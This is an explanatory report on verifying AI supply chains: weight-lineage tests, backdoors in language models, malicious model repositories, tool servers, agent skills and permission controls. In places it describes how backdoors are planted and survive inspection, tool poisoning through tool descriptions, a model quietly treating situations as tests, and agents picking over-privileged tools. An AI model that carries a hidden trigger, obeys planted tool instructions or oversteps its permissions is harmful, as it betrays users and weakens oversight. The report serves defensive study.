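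A distilled model, or student, usually starts from new random weights rather than its teacher's. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled students had an average lineage score of 0.002, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models and at least 0.855 for true descendants. These students were weak imitations, as distillation had raised their agreement with the teacher's top prediction by only 1.4 percentage points. But a better student would probably score just as low, since the score depends on inherited weights.

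The weight tests are correct about the weights, but an inventory based only on those tests would omit the teacher. The student may have learned the teacher's mistakes, and the teacher's licence may restrict the use of its outputs. The nearest equivalent in software is writing a new library by reproducing another one's results. Code matching would find no match, although the new library might have copied the old one's errors. Hugging Face has no standard label for this kind of link, so even an honest uploader can't declare it that way.

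A distilled model can still share weights with its teacher if the developer starts from the teacher's layers. That probably explains why Zhu and colleagues' second test linked DistilGPT2 to GPT-2 with a value of about 10⁻⁶³. An analyst therefore can't predict the result of a weight test from the word "distilled" in a model's description.

Output tests can add some evidence of distillation, because a distilled model is trained to imitate its teacher's outputs. If a model agrees with the suspected teacher much more often than suitable controls do, an auditor has a reason to question the supplier. But Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for fine-tuning and other light changes, so its precision and recall may not apply to distilled models. Similar training data could also produce similar outputs, and only controls trained on much the same data without the teacher could rule this out.

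The student's training text might be better evidence than its answers. A second kind of test from Kuditipudi and colleagues checks whether a particular model wrote a given text. The model's developer repeats the last part of training on reshuffled data, then compares how probable the text is under the original and retrained models. In trials with two OLMo models, the test gave median p-values of about 0.006 and 0.001 on 640 tokens of text, though individual results varied widely. A teacher's developer could run this test on the text used to train a suspected student. However, a supplier willing to hand over that text could just as easily name the teacher, so the test would mainly be useful in a dispute or a compulsory audit.

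## What can be verified by inspecting model weights

Comparing weights can show where a model came from, but a customer also wants to know whether it is safe to use. Cesarano and Monperrus hold that nobody can infer a trained component's behaviour by inspection alone, while a programmer can read a library's source code. But "inspection" covers several tasks, and weights are harder to inspect than source code for only some of them. The table also includes hosted models, whose providers keep the weights and sell access to the model.

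| Task | Source package | Open weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the contents | Yes | Yes, but they are only numbers | No |
| Confirming that the file is unaltered | Yes, with a hash | Yes, with a hash | No |
| Confirming how the file was made | Yes, if the build is reproducible | Rarely | Only by trusting the provider |
| Predicting what it does | Partly | Partly, and less reliably | Only by testing it |

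### Reading the numbers

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read every number in them. Until recently this was of little use, because a single weight means almost nothing. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from the raw weights of a small network what its developers had trained it to do. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes one of their tests. They trained four networks to play simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, pasted each network's weights into a prompt, and asked which game the network played. The model could not run code.

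*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. The models were therefore using the weights rather than guessing from the prompt. However, most of the information they used was in the input layer, which records where each kind of object appears on the board. A person can see the same information in a simple heatmap. On three new games that the researchers designed, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules, such as which action does what.

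In another experiment, Astra designed a strategy for playing Breakout and wrote it into a network by setting 815 of the network's 20,486 weights and leaving the rest at zero. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated the network into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The result shows that a language model can recover a program from weights if somebody has first compiled one into them. Suppliers train their models instead, and ordinary training gives nearly all the weights nonzero values.

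Whoever reads the weights may also get a correct answer from memory rather than from the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photos in which classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the others are animals. Opus 5.5 identified the collection and found the two groups. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 found the group in its new place but named the outputs in their usual order, so it called airplanes birds. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57% accurate for an animal classifier. Most of these were single runs, but they are a good reason to test such claims on unfamiliar data.

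Goworek and colleagues' audit of small language models is their most relevant test for a customer. Using only the weights, Astra picked out a poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning happened during training, and in 7 of 10 when it happened through extra training afterwards. It picked out a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. The online shop could learn from such an audit that something might be wrong with a model, but not what. The method would also have to work at a much larger scale, since company/support-7b has about 56,000 times as many weights as one of Ahmed's classifiers.

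### Confirming that the file is unaltered

Hashes work as well for weights as for packages. The shop can compare the hash of its copy of support-7b with one that the company publishes. If any of the seven billion weights had been changed, the hashes would differ.

The comparison is useless if an attacker can replace the published hash along with the file. A digital signature lets users detect such a replacement. The company signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This would protect the shop against an attacker who takes over an abandoned account name on Hugging Face, as long as the shop accepts only signatures made with the original owner's key.

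A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the file, but not that the training was honest or that nobody had broken into the company's systems beforehand. Software signing has the same weakness. In early 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call many companies' models, and the release stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the release carried a valid signature because the attackers had broken into the automated system that builds the library.

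Customers of a hosted model have no file to hash. They can only test the model, and the results may soon be out of date. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. There was no public changelog, and customers could not return to the older version.

### Confirming how the file was made

Most people install software as a compiled program, not as source code, so someone who reads the source also needs to know that the program came from it. A reproducible build makes this possible:

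1. The developer publishes the source code and an exact description of the build environment.
2. Another person compiles the same source in the same environment.
3. That person compares the hash of the result with the hash of the published program.

If the build is reproducible, the two files should be identical. A different hash suggests that something on the developer's build machine changed the program, even if the developer signed it in good faith.

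Training usually fails this test because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split each calculation into many parts and may add up the results in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced. Two runs with the same data and code therefore end with different weights and different hashes even without tampering, so a mismatch is not evidence of it.

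Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible", which is slightly too strong. Developers can force a fixed order of operations, though this slows training somewhat. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a setting for this, but its makers don't promise identical results on different hardware or in different versions. A harder problem is that an auditor would need the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training. The shop could not do this for base-7b, but it might manage it for the contractor's adapter, which is small and was trained on the shop's own support conversations.

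The usual substitute is an attestation, a signed statement of which inputs and steps produced a file. The software frameworks SLSA and in-toto define formats and rules for such statements. Cesarano and Monperrus object that attestations only move the point where the customer has to trust somebody. An attacker who controls the training cluster can produce a backdoored model with a valid attestation.

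One proposal is to limit the damage by dividing the process into steps. Many steps always give the same output for the same input, so an auditor can check those by repeating them, and only training would need an attestation.

| Step in making support-7b | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the training examples | Repeat it and compare hashes |
| Fine-tuning base-7b | Rely on an attestation |
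| Converting the weights to another file format | Repeat it and compare hashes |
| Quantizing the weights | Repeat it and compare hashes |

This would catch someone who tampers with the model during quantization, for example. It would also tie the company to one set of training examples, which an auditor could search for poisoned ones. But the company would have to show the auditor its data, and the customer would still have to take fine-tuning on trust, which is the step that gives a dishonest supplier the most opportunities.

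Two other proposals address the training step. In the first, researchers would measure how much honest runs differ, so that an auditor could repeat the training and check whether the published weights fall within the normal range. In the second, developers would train on processors with built-in security features that sign a record of what they ran. Cesarano and Monperrus consider both promising, but neither yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

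### Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. Its most ambitious goal is to break a model into parts that a person can understand and show how those parts produce its behaviour, which would let people verify what the model does by inspecting its weights. A complete account of this kind has proved difficult to produce. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that this was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but that the team now gives priority to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

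Lindsey also gives two reasons for the change besides difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more of what leads to its actions. Models have also broken into real computer systems, and investigators want to know why. People need tools that work now to address both problems.

Some of those tools translate a model's activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the activation. During an audit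 of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions showed that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed the findings by other methods. That confirmation matters because training rewards a description for helping the second copy reconstruct the activation, even if the description is false.

Anthropic runs monitors based on this kind of translation on its own models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The monitors also need a running model, as WeightWatch does, so they can help catch bad behaviour as it occurs, but a customer can't use them to inspect a file before installing it.

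Comparing weights sometimes reveals what tests of behaviour miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons (a network's hidden units) in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in their base models. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, in some cases from the weights. They also examined methods for making models unlearn dangerous knowledge about computer security, and most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A customer who only asked the model questions could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

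Some researchers in the field remain ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Many had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. One of their main examples was an old image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. After a few ordinary improvements to the model's design, with its size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

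Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, weights will be much easier to read than most people have assumed. But an inspector who knows what each neuron responds to could still fail to predict what billions of weights will do together on an untried input, just as a programmer can understand every function in a program and still overlook a fault. Reading the weights would help most with accidental faults and careless attackers. Deliberate deception by a supplier is harder to detect, and there are mathematical results about how far such a supplier can go.

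### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether the company could keep a secret way to change the decisions, and whether the bank could find out. They define a backdoor by comparison with honest training:

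- Honest training produces a classifier h, which answers 1 or −1.
- Dishonest training produces a classifier h′ and a secret key.
- With the key, its holder can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer, so that h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D flags both classifiers almost equally often:

Pr(D flags h′) − Pr(D flags h) ≈ 0

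"Efficient" means that the test's running time doesn't become impractically long as the model grows. If someone showed the bank one of the two classifiers at random, no efficient test would be noticeably more accurate than a coin toss at determining whether it was the backdoored one.

One of the two results the paper proves covers any classifier but assumes that the inspector can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Such an inspector cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Users of a hosted model have only this kind of access, so they can never rule out a backdoor by testing.

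The other result assumes that the inspector has everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer and random weights. Like much of cryptography, it also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions, but their proofs support this only for inspectors without the weights. For inspectors with the weights, they show that some models can contain backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect. They don't show that all backdoors are like this, or that anyone can hide one this well in a large language model. WeightWatch's successes are consistent with the theorem because it caught backdoors created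 by ordinary training, while someone was using the trigger.

The theorem also shows that an attestation can list the correct code and data even though the model has a backdoor. In the case where the inspector has the weights, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training needs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, in which case only one server has to be honest. The trainer could then prove mathematically that it ran the algorithm correctly, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also suits a customer who only rents computing power better than one who pays for expertise and so can't specify the algorithm.

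Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. The paper describes a way to plant a backdoor in any model and shows that it can survive further ordinary training, so the shop could not count on its contractor's adapter to remove one from support-7b.

### Reconstructing a trigger from examples

Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models come from poisoned data. The attacker adds training examples in which inputs with a trigger lead to a bad response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers can't make these backdoors impossible to reconstruct if their secret rule affects training only through the labels, that is, through which examples get the bad response. The argument takes four steps:

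1. The attacker has a secret rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger, and labels m examples with it.
2. Training on those examples succeeds only if the model learns to tell new triggers from other inputs.
3. The training procedure is therefore a method for learning V from m labelled examples.
4. A defender who has m labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of V.

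If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and reacts to 3% of harmless inputs, a copy made this way would be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. An attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule too complicated for anyone to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either and the backdoor wouldn't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples and fine-tuned the same base model. A score of 50% in the table is no better than guessing.

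| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on one number in a list of 16 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Mixes all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers, gave similar results. The attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was never more than two points lower.

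However, the defender must first get the labelled examples. The attacker can produce as many as needed, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't know any triggers, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights alone doesn't provide representative ones. Defenders may collect some by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, or from records of a past attack. The rates in the first row took 10,000 triggers, and with 100, neither side did much better than guessing.

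Existing tools can find some backdoor triggers by searching the model itself. Kaneko tested one, Piccolo, on backdoors that required up to ten pieces of text to appear together. With one or two pieces, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

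The proof also doesn't cover attackers who do more than label data. They might write the secret directly into the weights, tamper with the random numbers, optimise the training inputs against their rule, or have the model call an outside service. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method of this kind. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built one in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and claim that even an inspector who has the weights can't trigger the hidden behaviour.

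The result is therefore most reassuring when the supplier is honest and an outsider has slipped bad examples into its data. A dishonest supplier can use another method because it controls the whole training process. The shop can't tell from the finished weights which case applies.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible without access to the weights. Its methods draw on random self-reducibility, the property that a problem's answer for any input can be worked out from its answers for random inputs.

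Multiplication by a fixed number is a simple example. Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, and an attacker has made the model return a wrong output for the input 5. The customer picks a random number, such as 14, and queries the model on 14 and on 5 + 14 = 19. The model returns 42 and 57, and the customer subtracts to get the correct output for 5, which is 15, without sending 5 to the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and the customer draws the random numbers so that each query is equally likely to be any input, this method fails at most 2% of the time.

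This works only if the true answers have a suitable mathematical structure. The model doesn't affect whether they do, so the attacker can't defeat the method by designing a cleverer backdoor. Nobody knows of such a structure for replies to customers' messages, so the shop couldn't protect its assistant this way.

The 2022 paper offers a less demanding defence, adding random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger. The defender has to know roughly how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Adding enough noise to stop every trigger might also make the model useless for ordinary inputs.

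### The limits of reading source code

Source code is less transparent than the comparison with weights suggests. No tool can decide for every program whether it will do a particular harmful thing. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will send the user's password to a stranger. For any program P that only does arithmetic, we could write a new program that runs P and then sends the password. The new program sends it exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell this for every program, and Henry Rice later extended the result to practically every question about what programs do. Practical tools will therefore get some answers wrong, which is one reason reachability analysis misses real paths and reports false ones.

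A language model is simpler in this respect. It produces each token through a fixed series of calculations that always ends, and its input length is limited, so in principle someone could try every possible input. In practice, there are too many to try, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

People can also hide malicious code in software that anyone may read. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining trust, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard way to log in to remote machines. Part of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the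 release archive, which few people compare with the repository.

The usual checks would not have stopped the backdoor. Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer, so the archive had a valid signature. Anyone who rebuilt the program from that archive would have got the same backdoor and a matching hash, because a reproducible build shows only that a program came from its source, which may itself contain malicious code. Ordinary testing could not have triggered the backdoor either, since it responded only to commands signed with a particular private key.

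Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because SSH logins were taking about half a second too long. The first clue came from running the software, as it often does with models. Freund then traced the delay to particular files in particular releases and published an explanation that other programmers could check line by line, and Linux distributors went back to older versions. Inspecting a model's weights after such a clue reveals much less. In Goworek and colleagues' audits, Astra could often identify the poisoned model but could not determine what the poison did.

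## Code in model files, plugins, tool servers and agent skills

Analysts can read many of the files that come with a model's weights, although they cannot read the weights themselves as they would source code. A model repository may contain scripts and templates, and the application around the model uses ordinary packages. The methods for analysing libraries apply to all of these, but they are less reliable when a model chooses which tools to call while the application runs.

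### Executable parts of a model repository

Someone who downloads a model may run its supplier's code in any of these ways:

- Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call functions, so opening the file can run code.
- Some models have a design that the standard libraries can't build, so their developers supply a loading script. The transformers library runs it only if the user switches on an option called `trust_remote_code`.
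- A chat template arranges a conversation in the format that a model expects. It is a small program with conditions and loops. Libraries usually restrict what it can do, but it can still add text to the prompt that neither the user nor the application's developer wrote.

Weights-only formats such as Safetensors remove the danger in pickle files, which can run code when loaded. A Safetensors file holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. But a repository can still include a harmful script alongside the weight files, and the weights can still contain hidden behaviour.

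To measure how common loading scripts are, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, searched 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face and found custom code in 36,697 (1.74%). They identified these repositories by tags and file names, so some of the models may load without the custom code.

They then analysed the scripts like any other Python code. The repositories with custom code on Hugging Face and four similar sites contained 128,487 Python files. The researchers built a call graph starting from the files that run first, and kept the 67,009 files that loading a model could reach. They scanned those files with three code analysers and YARA, which searches for known malware patterns. The table gives the results for Hugging Face.

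| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding | Share of the tool's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | Assert statements, which check a programmer's assumptions | 78% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing | 98% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Unsafe loading of saved objects | 65% of those with a weakness type |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | Pattern of a file format for 3D graphics | 83% |

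These rates are a poor measure of danger. Assert statements are mostly harmless, and matching a file format isn't evidence of malware. Many of CodeQL's warnings are probably false alarms, because code for language models uses many variables called "token", a word that security tools associate with passwords. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Bandit has a precision of 90.79%, but even a correct report of an assert statement isn't a security problem. Semgrep's main finding, unsafe loading, is the most relevant because it can let a file run code.

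Hugging Face scans each upload for known malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords. Siddiq and colleagues also ran four scanners similar to those it uses, and none reported anything in the code that can run when a model is loaded. Those scanners mainly examine saved objects, so a clean result is weak evidence that scripts are safe. As of October 2025, none of the five sites fully isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

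Scanners can also miss malicious pickle files. According to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), attackers evaded one scanner by compressing their files in a format it was not designed to handle. The article also reports that the security company Protect AI scanned over four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, about 1.3%. Another company, JFrog, found just over 100 models that could run arbitrary code. The article calls these repositories "comprehensively compromised", a much stronger claim than either count supports.

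Suppose the online shop's support-7b comes with a loading script. The shop can list the script, keep it separate from its own code and read it, so all three questions can be answered in the usual way. However, the script does not appear in any package manifest, and it can change between downloads. If the shop switches on `trust_remote_code` without fixing the revision, it agrees to run whatever script the company publishes next. In discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, some developers thought `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load metadata.

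In May 2026, attackers put a harmful script in a fake OpenAI repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how they imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, using a similar name and copying its model card almost word for word. The script was in a file called loader.py, so inspecting the weights would not have revealed it. The script fetched a program that steals passwords from Windows machines.

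The number of victims is unknown. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports over 240,000 downloads within 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thought this count was probably inflated, and automated accounts had supplied most of the repository's likes. Downloading the files also did not infect a machine unless the user started one of the scripts.

### The packages under an AI system

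Loading scripts and applications both depend on packages, and the usual dependency graph applies to them unchanged. Cesarano and Monperrus measured this graph for 48 open-source projects that together cover the work of an AI system, from collecting data to answering users. They included only projects with documented production use and resolved each project's dependencies with its own package manager.

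| | Packages or projects | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Projects chosen directly | 48 | 82.6 million |
| Direct dependencies they declare | 4,664 | – |
| Transitive dependencies | 11,508 | 309 million |

Dependencies add 3.7 lines of code for every line in the 48 projects. More than half of the directly chosen code, 51 million lines, belongs to general infrastructure such as container and monitoring software. The 11,508 packages probably include the direct dependencies, because the paper describes them as the complete set that the projects resolve to, even though it calls them transitive. Adding the two package counts could therefore count many packages twice.

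No single product needs all 48 projects, and the online shop's assistant would use far fewer. But the count leaves out the transitive dependencies of C and C++ projects, as well as links that exist only at run time, such as those to graphics drivers. An analyst can use it to gauge scale, but not as the size of a typical system.

Many AI packages depend on the same few libraries. In *Understanding Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a graph of 15,725 PyPI and npm packages related to language models. Over 1,300 of them depended directly or indirectly on transformers. A fault in transformers would therefore trigger a package-level alert for all of those, although many, like the Maven packages, might never call the faulty function.

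An attack can enter through a package that the product doesn't contain, as happened to LiteLLM in March 2026. Cesarano and Monperrus trace the break-in at LiteLLM's build system to a compromised dependency of that system. An application's lockfile lists LiteLLM but not the tools used to build it, so no customer could have found the weak point by resolving dependencies.

The malicious LiteLLM release was available for a few hours. The Next Web reports that it may have exposed an estimated 500,000 credentials, including keys for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Meta paused its AI data work. LiteLLM was an attractive target because a program that calls many companies' models needs a key from each company.

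A lockfile would have protected applications that did not update during those hours. It would also have let their developers check afterwards whether they had installed the bad release. A vulnerability scanner could not have helped at first, because nobody had yet reported the release. In other attacks on AI developers that spring, malicious releases were online for even less time, 42 minutes for PyTorch Lightning and 90 minutes for a Bitwarden tool.

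### Local servers, remote servers and skills

The online shop's assistant uses a remote server to track parcels. Suppose the shop also installs an open-source tool server that looks up orders in its database, and a skill with instructions for handling refunds. The three differ in what an analyst can see.

| Question | Order server (local) | Parcel server (remote) | Refund skill |
|---|---|---|---|
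| Inventory: what is present? | A package and its dependencies | An address and today's list of tools | A folder of files, but not everything the text refers to |
| Boundary: which part is whose? | Separate files and a separate process | The firm's code stays on its own machines | Separate files, but the text joins the shop's own instructions in the prompt |
| Inspection: what does it do? | An analyst can read and run the code | An analyst can only send requests | An analyst can read the text, but its effect depends on the model |

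The order server resembles a library in that its manifest lists its dependencies and an analyst can trace calls through its code. A plugin is even more like a library, because it runs inside the application and usually has the same access to data as the application. However, *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) notes that ordinary analysers don't model a tool server's tool descriptions, and presents an analyser that examines the descriptions and the code together. It can reveal, for instance, that a server can run commands or write files.

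The boundary is clearer for the parcel server than for any library, because none of the delivery firm's code reaches the shop. This also makes the shop's inventory poor, since it can't see which libraries the firm uses or whether the firm passes requests to another company. Testing is also difficult because some calls have real effects. The shop can safely look up a parcel's location, but it can't test a function that cancels deliveries without cancelling one.

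Skills often contain no code. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three registries. Only 12% to 16% of those from GitHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory contained a script, compared with 44% of those from ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw. A code analyser would have nothing to examine in most of the skills without scripts.

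Anyone can read a skill's instructions, but no fixed rule determines how an agent will act on them. If the refund skill tells the agent to refund customers whose parcels are "a few days late", one model may do so after two days and another after five. Replacing the model can change what the skill does, even though its files and their hashes stay the same. An agent may also never load the instructions, because agents load skills in stages and bring only the material they need into the prompt (*SkillProbe*, 2026).

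### Why the call graph stops at the model

In simplified form, the shop's code for using tools has two lines:

```
request = model.generate(message, tools)
result = tools[request.name](request.arguments)
```

The model returns a tool's name and arguments, and the program then calls that tool. An analyser can follow the first line into the library that runs the model, but the calls there end in matrix multiplications, and none leads to the parcel server. The analyser can find the call in the second line but not its target, because the model supplies the tool's name only when the program runs.

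This resembles reflection in Java, but with reflection a person can often find the name elsewhere in the code. The name of the tool a model calls depends on the customer's message, the rest of the prompt and the model's weights. If the program picks the model's words partly at random, the same message may even lead to different tools on different days.

An analyser can still draw an arrow from the model to every tool on the list, as long as it marks the arrows as possible calls:

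```
                            ┌┄┄> find_order    (local server)
shop.answer ──> model ┄┄┄┄┄┄┼┄┄> track_parcel  (remote server)
                            └┄┄> issue_refund  (shop's own code)
```

These arrows don't show the order of the calls. With k tools and at most n calls, the number of possible sequences is

k + k² + … + kⁿ

Three tools allow 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 possible sequences of one to four calls. Twenty tools allow 168,420. Some risks depend on the sequence. Reading a customer's record and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending an email after reading the record could leak it.

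*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser that draws such graphs automatically. In the paper's example program, one agent searches the web and may hand its task to another, which can send email after someone approves. The program never calls the second agent or the email tool directly. It only names them in lists that a software framework interprets, so an ordinary call graph omits the connection. AgentFlow applies the rules of five frameworks and can draw a path from the search agent through the approval step to the email tool.

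The researchers ran the analyser on 5,399 agent programs and reported 238 risks, each a possible path for untrusted text to influence a powerful tool. The analyser can't determine whether the model would ever take any of these paths.

*AgentRaft* (2026) builds a graph of the links between tools. It first uses static analysis to find pairs in which one tool's output has a suitable type to be the other's input. Unrelated functions, such as one for reading email and one for reading files, might match in this way, so a language model then removes pairs that make no sense. This makes the graph smaller, but if the model wrongly removes a pair, the graph will lack a link that an agent could use.

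The tools an agent calls contain ordinary code, so static analysis can resume there. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) examined 67 repositories of agent software and found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file. For 41% of them, the analyser found evidence that input from outside the function, such as an argument chosen by a model, might influence the operation. For 13%, it found a possible safeguard, such as a list of allowed commands. The analysis mostly covers one piece of code at a time, so the true shares may be higher.

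A sensitive operation is not necessarily a vulnerability. Cui tested 22 cases by reproducing them. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards prevented the other 20. The 22 were not a random sample, so the ratio can't be applied to the rest.

### Descriptions that act as input

Unlike edits to a library's documentation, edits to a tool's description can change how a program runs. The description goes into the prompt, and the model uses it to decide when to call the tool and what to send.

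Suppose the delivery firm changes the parcel tool's description from "Find a parcel by its tracking number" to "Find a parcel by its tracking number and the customer's phone number." From the next conversation on, the assistant may send phone numbers to the firm. Neither the shop's code nor its model has changed, so an analyst who compares only their versions would not find the cause.

The model receives the descriptions of all its tools together, so text from one supplier can affect how the model uses another supplier's tool. This is a milder form of the problem with fine-tuned weights. The shop can tell who wrote each sentence in the prompt, but not which sentence caused a particular call. It can remove a description and repeat the conversation several times to test its effect, which takes far less work than retraining the model.

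Security researchers use the name tool poisoning for attacks that hide instructions to the model in a tool's description.

### What permission lists and logs recover

A permission list restores some of the information missing from the call graph. If ordinary code outside the model enforces the list, an analyst can read the list and know that some calls can't happen, whatever the model writes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which developers can set limits. The rules in the table are invented for the shop.

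| Level | Rule for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Tools it can see | Tracking and refunds, but not the tool that edits prices |
| Individual calls | No refund before it has looked up the order |
| Arguments | At most €50, and only to the card that paid |
| Data it receives | The delivery firm's reply without the driver's name |
| Delegation | A second agent that translates messages gets no tools |

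Limits on arguments matter because a tool's name reveals little about the harm a call could do. For example, a refund of €5 and one of €5,000 use the same function. The list also covers only the shop's side of a remote call. It can stop the assistant from sending a phone number, but it can't control what the delivery firm does with data it has received.

Developers often leave such decisions to the user, who has to approve each action. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company whose users approved 93% of the requests from its coding agent. The users may have approved requests without reading them, or most of the requests may have been reasonable. The paper also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose tools with unnecessary privileges over 30% of the time. Developers therefore can't rely on the model to choose the least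 powerful tool that will do the job.

An execution log records the calls that did happen, with their arguments and results. If the shop enforces its permissions correctly, then

logged calls ⊆ possible calls ⊆ permitted calls

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also included on the right. The shop can list the logged and permitted calls but not the possible ones between them. If the log for a month contains no refunds, the assistant may still issue one tomorrow. This is the same weakness that any test of running software has, and a static call graph compensates for it only when the program fixes its own calls.

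Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a customer's address leaks, the shop can check the logs to see whether the assistant sent it to the delivery firm. To find out why, the shop also needs to know which component versions were in use. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend attaching identifiers for the model, the prompt template and other components to every response, and note that mainstream serving software can't yet do this. The shop could also save the parcel server's tool descriptions, since it may be unable to retrieve the old ones later.

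### Measurements of tool servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the most complete recent measurement of tool servers. It covers all 21,643 servers listed in the public Model Context Protocol registry in August 2026, along with 72,606 records of their versions. Kraishan used a scanner to search the source code of the 14,353 servers for which it was available for 31 patterns of insecure code, and checked 294 of the findings by hand.

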